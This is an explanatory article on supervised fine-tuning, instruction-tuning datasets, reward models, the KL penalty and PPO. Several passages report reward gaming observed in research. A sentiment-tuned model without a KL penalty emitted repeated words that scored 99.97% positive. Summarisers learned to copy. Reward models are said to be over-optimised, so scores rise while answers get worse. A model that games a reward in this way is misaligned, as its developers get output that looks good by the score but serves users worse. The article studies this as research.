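# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback before reasoning models, and the limits set by human-labelled data

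## What post-training adds to a language model

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. It turns software that continues documents into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. From about 2021 to 2024, developers did this mainly in two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers, many of them written by people for this purpose. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people judging which of two answers is better. A separate model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. Both steps require new human labour, whereas the earlier training needs only existing text and computers.

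### A model that continues text

Post-training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token, a chunk of text that is often a word or a piece of one. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. To generate text, software draws one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. This requires no human labels, because the text already contains the right answer at every position. GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind much of the early work on assistants, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

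A model of that size holds a lot of information about the moon landing, but a plain request may not bring it out. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that introduced an early assistant called InstructGPT, gives the example prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with a list of similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because an instruction like that on a web page may well be part of a list, in which case another instruction is more likely to come next than an answer. Hewitt similarly points out in *Postraining I*, a set of lecture notes for Columbia University, that the most likely text after a question may be another question, even when the model's parameters store the answer.

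The fault shows up in milder forms too. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, shows a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush, correctly, and then runs on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. (Lambert adds that base models have since become more flexible, as developers have changed the mix of data in the later part of pretraining.)

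A user can get around the problem without more training by putting a worked example before the moon prompt, such as a request to explain rain to a six-year-old followed by a suitable explanation. An explanation then becomes the more likely continuation because it fits the pattern. The drawback, Hewitt points out, is that the computer has to process the longer prompt every time. Fine-tuning avoids this by building the behaviour into the parameters.

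Developers need two kinds of data for that, demonstrations and comparisons. A demonstration is a prompt together with an answer to imitate. For the moon prompt, a labeller (a person whom the laboratory pays to write or judge answers) might write, "Some people flew to the moon in a rocket, walked on it and came home." SFT raises the probability of that answer. A comparison consists of two answers and a choice between them. Lambert gives a pair for the same prompt. One describes the Apollo program culminating in a landing in 1969 and the collection of samples. The other describes people building a special rocket, two astronauts walking around and everyone coming home safely. Both answer the prompt accurately enough. A labeller who keeps the six-year-old in mind will presumably pick the second. Choosing takes less effort than writing an answer, but it records much less, because it leaves out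 the reason for the preference and its strength.

### Probability, reward and KL divergence

Write x for the prompt and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken with everything before it in view:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.04, the product of the three. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens and their probabilities are tiny, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

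In reinforcement learning, a policy, written π, is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained and the actions are its answers. The reward r(x, y) is a number for how good answer y is as a response to prompt x. The model is trained to increase the expected reward, which is the average reward over the answers it produces. Suppose the model gives only Lambert's two answers, each half the time, and the textbook answer has a reward of 0 and the child's answer a reward of 1. The expected reward is then 0.5, and training can raise it by shifting probability from the textbook answer to the child's answer.

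With two known answers that would be the end of the matter. In practice nobody can write a formula for a good explanation to a six-year-old, so a reward model has to estimate one from comparisons, and its estimates are only as good as its acquaintance with answers of that kind. A policy that drifts into unfamiliar text may earn high scores that mean nothing. Developers therefore also measure how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

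KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum, over all answers y, of π(y | x) × ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

In the moon example, the reference model gives each of the two answers a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the child's answer 0.9 and the textbook answer 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If training had not changed the policy, the divergence would be zero. If the reference model had given the child's answer a probability of only 0.001, the same final policy would have a divergence of about 5.9 nats. The divergence is small when training shifts probability among answers that were already common, and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model hardly ever gave.

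RLHF subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. With a multiplier of 0.5 in the first example, a policy that gives the child's answer 90% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.18 = 0.72. A policy that always gives the child's answer scores 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The best policy for this multiplier gives the child's answer about 88% of the time.

### From backflips to summaries

People had trained software on human judgements well before language models became capable. Lambert traces the practice back to TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored a program's actions one by one. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge less than 1% of that experience and trained a network to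 supply the rest of the rewards.

Their labellers watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the one that showed better behaviour. The team asked for comparisons because people were more consistent at comparing clips than at giving absolute scores. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward, which the learner never saw. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The human-trained agent never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat an agent trained on the real score, apparently because labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each of these human-feedback results comes from a single run, so the details may not be reliable. In the most telling case, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no score to compare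 with, from 900 comparisons that took the researchers less than an hour to make.

Labels looked cheap at this point. Christiano and colleagues estimated that labelling for an Atari run cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and they saw little to gain from cutting labelling costs further. When they collected every comparison at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that people have to keep judging the agent's behaviour as its policy changes.

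Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Changing the model's style needed few labels. From 5,000, each a choice of the best of four continuations, the model learned to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and labellers preferred its output to the untuned model's in 88% and 86% of cases respectively. Raising the number of labels to 20,000 made no clear difference. The KL penalty was essential. When the team removed it in a side experiment that used an automatic sentiment score instead of human judges, the model produced strings of repeated words that the scorer rated as 99.97% positive.

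Summarisation went less well because of how labellers judged the summaries. After training on 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for the posts and 84% for the articles. They slightly preferred an even simpler method, which reproduced the first three sentences of the source. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and checking whether a sentence appears in the source is a quick way to check that it is true. Ziegler and colleagues, who called their models "smart copiers", thought the limiting factor was the quality of the data.

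In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set out to fix that problem. They sent comparisons out in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). They produced 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on them to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitating the references.

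That result made the method well known, but some of the preference came from the models' summaries being longer. After a correction for length, a larger model with 6.7 billion parameters was still preferred about 65% of the time. A more serious problem is that the imitating model learned from lower-quality data, the summaries Reddit users had written under their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equal amount of careful demonstrations, so the study cannot separate the benefit of comparisons from the benefit of careful work by well-paid labellers. The comparisons alone took labellers thousands of hours, or minutes per comparison, whereas comparing Christiano's clips had taken three to five seconds. Reinforcement learning for the larger model used about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days.

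### The years 2021 to 2024, and the question they leave

All three studies dealt with narrow tasks. In 2021, researchers began trying to make one model follow any written request. They started with instruction tuning, which is SFT on many tasks phrased as instructions. FLAN and T0, each a collection of such tasks and the models trained on it, date from that year. In January 2021 OpenAI also gave its customers an early InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then added comparisons and reinforcement learning in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and ChatGPT followed later that year. The period ended in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the reasoning models, which learn largely from rewards that a program can check. Training on human preferences continued, but Lambert judged in March 2026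 that it was evolving far more slowly than the rest of the field and outside its main focus.

Pretraining grew enormously over much the same years. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes the growth from models with 345 million parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion, along with increases in training data and computing power. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Lambert gives 5 to 50 trillion or more as common today. A developer who wanted a better base model could gather more text and buy more computing time. Post-training was much smaller in scale. For InstructGPT, it took less than 2% of the computing and data that pretraining had used.

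Pretraining could grow by adding text and machines, but post-training stayed small. OpenAI said that post-training mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already has. If that is right, a small amount may have been enough. But post-training may also have stayed small because good human labels were too expensive to buy in bulk, or because more labels would have helped little. Stiennon and colleagues found an early hint of this last possibility in their summarisation work. Doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8%. Doubling the comparisons also took twice the labour, whereas a larger model needed only more computing.

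## Supervised fine-tuning: learning from example answers

SFT trains a model to predict the next token, as pretraining does, but on demonstrations instead of web pages. The method is simple, and most of the difficulty is in getting good demonstrations. In 2021, Google and a large academic collaboration each made them cheaply by rewriting existing research datasets as instructions. OpenAI paid people to write new answers, then compared its own model with models trained on the rewritten datasets.

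### The loss on a demonstration

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. In SFT it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated answer y after the prompt x:

loss = −ln π(y | x) = −ln π(y₁ | x) − ln π(y₂ | x, y₁) − ln π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

In the earlier example, the three tokens of the answer had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The three terms are 0.69, 0.92 and 1.61, and the loss is their sum, 3.22. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer rises from 0.04 to 0.15 and the loss falls to 1.90. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to give exactly this answer.

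Half of the original loss comes from the third token, to which the model gave the lowest probability. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, which is 0.8 for the third token and 0.5 for the first. A labeller's unexpected word therefore changes the model more than a predictable one, whether the word corrects a factual error or is just an odd turn of phrase.

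During training, the model always sees the labeller's earlier tokens, even where it would have chosen differently. In use, it has to continue from its own tokens. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to behaviour cloning, an older method in which software copies an expert's actions, and points out that both have the same weakness. An early mistake can take the model into situations that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

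The loss also doesn't reliably show when to stop training. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through their demonstrations. The model was already overfitting after one pass, judging by its loss on held-out demonstrations, but people rated its answers more highly after further passes. This is probably because the loss measures the probability of one particular wording and doesn't count equally good answers in other words.

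### Why the prompt usually stays out of the loss

The model has to read the prompt, but developers usually don't train it to produce the prompt. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available instruction data, multiplies each token's term in the loss by 1 if the token is in the answer and by 0 if it is in the prompt. In a conversation with several turns, the loss includes all of the assistant's turns and none of the user's.

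One reason is that an assistant's job is to answer questions, not predict them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training on prompts wastes some of the learning signal and can lead the model to memorise them. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes a model built mainly for Arabic, gives the more practical reason that leaving out the prompt avoids penalising short answers. Suppose a prompt contains a 200-token passage and the answer is three tokens long. If every token counted equally, the answer would supply fewer than 2% of the terms in the loss.

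Two papers propose alternatives to this convention. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes including the instruction in the loss as well as the answer, and leaving out only the fixed markers that separate them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes separate weights for prompt tokens and answer tokens. The usual loss is then the special case with a weight of 0 for prompts and 1 for answers. The reason for separate weights is that a model with no training signal from prompts may handle unfamiliar ones badly, while full weight on answers may make it rely too heavily on common answer patterns. This concern seems most plausible for data in which thousands of answers are just "yes" or "no", as in much of the early instruction data.

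### Research datasets rewritten as instructions

By 2021, researchers had built many datasets for training and testing language software. A sentiment dataset pairs film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". A dataset for natural language inference pairs two sentences with a label for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To turn such a dataset into demonstrations, someone writes a template, which is an instruction with gaps for the data. One template for inference is a question about whether the second sentence is true if the first is. If the first sentence is "Two dogs are asleep on the sofa" and the second is "An animal is asleep", the answer is "yes". A template that takes a few minutes to write can convert thousands of labelled examples, and nobody has to write the answers because they come from the labels.

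In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues did this with 62 datasets and ten templates for each. They then fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on the result to produce FLAN. Training took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the base model's pretraining corpus.

To test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, the team sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and tested each model only on clusters it had not trained on. A model tested on inference was not trained on any inference datasets, or on any paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are similar. This was a stricter test than holding out individual datasets, and it required a separate model for each cluster.

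FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. Wei and colleagues used separate development data to choose FLAN's best template for each dataset, which somewhat favours FLAN. Comparing FLAN with its own base model is more informative because the two differ only in the fine-tuning. On French-to-English translation, the base model scored 7.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and FLAN scored 35.5. But the base model reached 34.7 with five worked examples in its prompt. The base model already had most of the ability, as OpenAI's talk of "unlocking" would suggest, and fine-tuning mainly removed the need for examples.

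However, on the first part of ANLI, a deliberately difficult inference dataset, fine-tuning raised accuracy and examples in the prompt did not. Guessing gives 33.3%. The base model scored 39.6% without examples and 39.0% with five, while the fine-tuned model, FLAN, averaged 47.7%.

Instruction tuning helped much less when the task was already to complete a sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tests, which covered common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. Wei and colleagues explain that an instruction adds little when the task is the same as in pretraining.

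They also tested whether the instructions mattered, since the gains might have come simply from training on many tasks. Without instructions, a translation example was just an English sentence followed by a French one. The average score on four held-out task clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Putting the task and dataset names before each example recovered about half of the loss.

### Smaller models and more varied prompts

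Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, ran a similar experiment with T0, a model less than a tenth of FLAN's size. T0 started from an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, in which one part of the network reads the prompt and another writes the answer. T0 was therefore never trained to produce prompts, so there was no need to mask them. The team collected 62 datasets covering 12 tasks and used four of the tasks only for testing.

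Their prompts came from 36 volunteers at 24 institutions, whom they encouraged to be inventive. One prompt for spotting paraphrases is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two questions. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 test datasets, although GPT-3 had about 16 times as many parameters. T0's figure for each dataset is the median over all of its prompts, while GPT-3's comes from a single prompt. This difference may matter a good deal, because when Sanh and colleagues tried ten prompts with GPT-3 on one inference dataset, the prompt from the original GPT-3 work scored 58.8% and the other nine had a median of 53%, close to chance.

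Both exceptions were sentence-completion tests. On one, HellaSwag, removing the instruction from the prompt raised T0's median score from about 34% to 58%, which supports Wei and colleagues' explanation of FLAN's weak results on this kind of task.

The studies disagree about whether instruction tuning helps small models. Wei and colleagues found that it made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, and they suggested that the training tasks had used up the models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw a T5 model with only 3 billion parameters improve, so capacity alone looks like a poor explanation. The studies also disagree about the value of extra templates, which made almost no difference to FLAN, whereas T0's median score rose on 8 of 11 datasets when its trainers went from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7. Sanh and colleagues suspect that T5's different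 pretraining and their own more varied prompts account for both disagreements, but they did not test the two explanations separately.

### What adding tasks bought

Converting one more dataset takes little work, so it was natural to add more. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, scores on unfamiliar clusters rose as the number of training clusters increased from one to seven, and showed no sign of levelling off. Only the sentiment analysis cluster added almost nothing. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved scores by almost 10% on average. The team behind T0 trained it on 39 datasets. Its median score rose on all five test datasets when they increased the number to 49, and again when they increased it to 55.

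Google fine-tuned on a much larger scale in 2022 with Flan-PaLM, which Chung and colleagues built from the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), they trained it on 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets, and it beat PaLM by 9.4% on average. Some of that gain may have come from another change, adding demonstrations that work through their reasoning before answering. The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions* reports that performance rose steeply up to 282 tasks and only slightly from there to the full 1,836.

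*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of the number of tasks more closely by training T5 models on random selections of between 8 tasks and the whole collection. Scores on unfamiliar tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 8 tasks to 282 is about five doublings, and going from 282 to 1,836 is fewer than three. If Flan-PaLM followed the same pattern, the last 1,554 tasks would have raised its scores about half as much as the 274 before them. On tasks included in the training, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly, most of all in the smaller models.

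The number of tasks is a crude measure. Longpre and colleagues estimate that 1,556 of the 1,836 came from a single earlier collection, Super-Natural Instructions. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter T5 model show how much the mixture mattered. The scores below are for MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Training data | MMLU score |
|---|---|
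| Full Flan collection of 2022 | 50.3% |
| Full collection without worked reasoning | 47.5% |
| Full collection without prompts that contain worked examples | 47.3% |
| Full collection without balancing the sources | 45.4% |
| Full collection without inverted tasks | 41.7% |
| The prompt collection behind T0, with all its datasets | 46.1% |
| The original FLAN data of 2021 | 41.4% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6% |

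The model trained on Super-Natural Instructions did worse than the one trained on FLAN's original 62 datasets, although it trained on about 25 times as many tasks by each collection's own count. Inverting tasks made the largest difference of the four techniques, adding 8.6 percentage points without any new labels. A developer inverts a task by swapping its input and output, so a set of questions with answers also provides examples of writing a question for a given answer. Longpre and colleagues warn against expecting more tasks to keep improving results unless the tasks are also varied and of good quality. Their collection already included most of the tasks in its predecessors, which suggests that the supply of ready-made tasks was becoming harder to extend.

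### Answers written for the purpose

Research datasets cover the tasks that researchers want to score. Few of them include anything like a customer's request for a story about a bear at the beach. OpenAI instead started with requests like this one and paid people to answer them.

Customers of the original GPT-3 rarely submitted plain instructions, because the model didn't follow them well, so Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to write the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, which the labellers had to keep varied. Others combined an instruction with several worked examples, and a third group was based on uses that people had described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's service. The team used these prompts to train an early InstructGPT and offered it in the Playground, a web page for trying out models. Customers began to write instructions there, and these became the main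 source of prompts for later versions.

OpenAI told Playground users that it might train on their data, and it did not use data from customers who had built its models into their own products. The team removed near-duplicate prompts by checking for long shared openings, accepted at most 200 prompts per user and filtered personal information out of the training set. They also put all of a user's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so that a model could not score well just by having trained on earlier requests from the same user.

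OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write the answers. It instructed them to work out what the user wanted, even when the prompt only implied it through examples or an unfinished text, and to skip prompts that were too unclear. They also had to consider whether an answer was true and whether it might do harm. These aims can conflict, as when a user asks for something dangerous. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

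Demonstrations are harder to check than comparisons. When two people compare the same answers, a developer can count how often they agree, and OpenAI's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Two people who each write a story about a wise frog will produce different stories, and both may be good. The controls that Ouyang and colleagues describe apply mainly to the writers. Candidates took a screening test of their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and their ability to spot harmful text. Those who passed received detailed instructions for each task, along with training and a shared chat room like those Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries. Even with these controls, labellers may misread what the user meant, because they did not write the prompt.

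### OpenAI's test of the two sources

OpenAI compared this approach with the cheaper one. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN data and, separately, on about a million from the T0 data. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN-tuned model's 78% of the time and to the T0-tuned model's 79% of the time.

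Those figures overstate the advantage of labeller-written answers, because InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning on human comparisons. A fairer comparison is with the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained only on demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the FLAN-tuned model to this version 29.8% of the time and the T0-tuned model 26.8% of the time. Training on a small set of demonstrations close to what customers wanted had worked better than training on a dataset more than 70 times as large. Models tuned on the rewritten datasets still did better than plain GPT-3, and about as well as GPT-3 with carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

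Ouyang and colleagues attributed the result to the contents of the datasets. Researchers favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. The team also thought research datasets would struggle to match the variety of real requests. The form of the answers probably mattered too, because a model fine-tuned mostly on labels and short factual answers has had little training in writing a story or listing ideas for a career change.

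The test favoured OpenAI's data because its prompts came from the same kind of customer as the training prompts, but the team also helped the competing models by choosing the FLAN and T0 versions that scored best on OpenAI's own reward model. The test measured how well models handled the requests that OpenAI received in those years, and a different test could well have ranked them differently. Longpre and colleagues note that models tuned on human feedback had gained on open-ended tasks at the expense of many traditional ones. Ouyang and colleagues expected the most broadly capable model to come from combining both kinds of data. That was difficult for researchers outside the large companies. Anyone could download FLAN's datasets, but the answers that companies had paid for mostly stayed private.

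## Learning from comparisons: reward models, PPO and DPO

A comparison can be useful even when neither answer is worth copying, because the labeller only has to choose the better one. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every answer, so developers train a reward model on the comparisons to provide one. They then usually train the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Both methods usually rely on the same assumption about how people choose between answers.

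### From choices to scores

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a hidden score r, and the scores determine how often people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives a simpler form:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

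Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a score of 1.2 and B has a score of 0.2, the difference is 1 and A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73%.

Nobody can observe the scores, but developers can observe the choices. They train the reward model by the same principle as in SFT, making what people actually did more probable. If y_w is the answer that the labeller chose and y_l is the one that the labeller rejected, the loss is:

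loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Suppose the reward model scores two answers 1.2 and 0.2. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second. Training raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the rejected answer being chosen. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the model changes most when the labeller makes a choice it had rated unlikely.

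A single comparison doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was, but many comparisons together give some indication. If labellers choose A over B 73 times out of 100, the average loss is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. Labellers rarely judge the same pair that often, so the reward model has to generalise from similar pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the predicted preference rate for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time. Real preferences may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, or may differ between labellers, and a single score per answer can't represent either.

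### Training on rankings

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. Stiennon and colleagues started from their SFT model and added a layer that outputs a single score for a whole post and summary. After training, they shifted all the scores by a constant so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. This doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on differences between scores.

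Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. A reward model of 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning with it would have needed much more compute.

Labellers spend much of their time reading the prompt, so it makes sense to ask for more than one judgement about it. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose the best of four answers, and modelled these choices with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that has four terms in the denominator instead of two. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a complete ranking of between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. OpenAI's 33,000 training prompts would therefore have produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million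 comparisons, before the team dropped the ties.

The 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine answers carry less information than 36 independent comparisons would, because they all reflect one person's view of the same answers. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer could appear in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the comparisons from a prompt in one batch and averaging their losses, so a prompt with nine answers carried no more weight than a prompt with four. The reward model then predicted held-out comparisons much more accurately.

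Keeping the comparisons together also saves computation, because the reward model processes each of the nine answers only once, and subtracting their scores gives all 36 differences. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons. The reward model still overfitted if trained for more than one pass through the data, whereas SFT had benefited from 16 passes through the demonstrations.

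### How well the scores predict people

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each group held out in turn. The models scored the preferred answer higher 72.4% of the time for labellers whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for held-out labellers, compared with 50% for guessing. Two labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller's choice did.

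The small drop for new labellers suggests the model had mostly learned preferences that labellers share. But the held-out labellers came from the same pool and passed the same screening, so the test can't show how well the scores would predict the preferences of OpenAI's customers, let alone people in general.

In an earlier experiment, Ziegler and colleagues compared training on a learned score with training on the real one. They replaced the labellers with a program that always chose the text with the more positive sentiment. Using a reward model trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, they raised sentiment nearly as far as they did by training on the program's own score. This was an easy case because the program's choices were always consistent.

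A reward model that is wrong about three choices in ten can still be useful, because training averages over many answers and random errors partly cancel out. Consistent errors do not cancel out, so if the model scores long answers too highly, training will make answers longer. With enough training, such errors lead to over-optimisation, in which the score rises while the answers get worse.

### Reward minus a penalty

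This is one reason for the KL penalty. With β as its multiplier, the standard objective for the policy π is:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is usually the SFT model. Since the divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, a developer can charge each sampled answer its own share:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose the reward model gives an answer a score of 1.2, and training has made that answer about 150 times as likely as under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5. With β at 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, and the reward falls to 1.1. With β at 0.2, the penalty would be 1, and the reward would fall to 0.2.

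The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score accurately. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it also discourages the policy from settling on a single answer. In their work on style, Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only whether the text was cheerful or descriptive.

Choosing β is difficult because its effect is hard to predict. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically, raising it by up to 2% at a time when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below.

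### One step of PPO

SFT raises the probability of a fixed text. In RLHF, the policy produces the text by drawing tokens at random, and there is no way to compute directly how a small change in the parameters would alter the tokens drawn. Reinforcement learning instead has the policy produce some answers, then makes the tokens in the better ones more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, where an action might be moving a joint. For a language model, an action is choosing a token.

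Each training step begins by sampling answers from the policy. For InstructGPT, the policy answered 512 customer prompts per step. The reward model then gave each answer one score, applied at its end, while the KL penalty applied at every token, because the log ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens.

The next task is to estimate the advantage, which measures how much better things turned out than expected. A reward of 1.0 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO therefore uses another network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come from the prompt and the tokens so far. Leave the KL penalty aside and suppose the value function predicts 0.4 before a certain token and 0.9 after it, and that the answer finally earns 1.0. There are two natural estimates of that token's advantage:

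- The change in the prediction, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. This gives the token credit only for its immediate effect, but any error in the value function goes straight into the estimate.
- The final reward minus the first prediction, 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. This depends less on the value function, but it includes the effects of all the later tokens, some of them down to luck.

The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, blends the two estimates. A setting λ controls the blend, from 0 for only the first estimate to 1 for only the second. Training also reduces the squared error of the value function's predictions. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks for the value function and the policy, because training a shared network to predict rewards could damage the policy's language ability early on. They initialised the value function with the reward model's parameters.

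The last part is the clipped update. For each token, PPO computes the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the answer was sampled. If A is the advantage, training tries to increase this quantity:

the smaller of: ratio × A, and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2, which makes the limits 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and has an advantage of 0.6, raising its probability to 0.11 increases the quantity from 0.60 to 0.66, and raising it to 0.12 gives 0.72. Above 0.12 the quantity stays at 0.72, so training gains nothing more from this token by raising its probability further. If the advantage is −0.6, training lowers the token's probability, and the quantity stops increasing once the probability reaches 0.08.

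Taking the smaller of the two values matters when an update has gone the wrong way. Suppose the token with an advantage of −0.6 has become more likely, and its probability is now 0.15. The clipped value would be −0.72 however high the probability went, so using it would not push the probability back down. The unclipped value is −0.90, which is smaller, so PPO uses it and pushes the probability back down.

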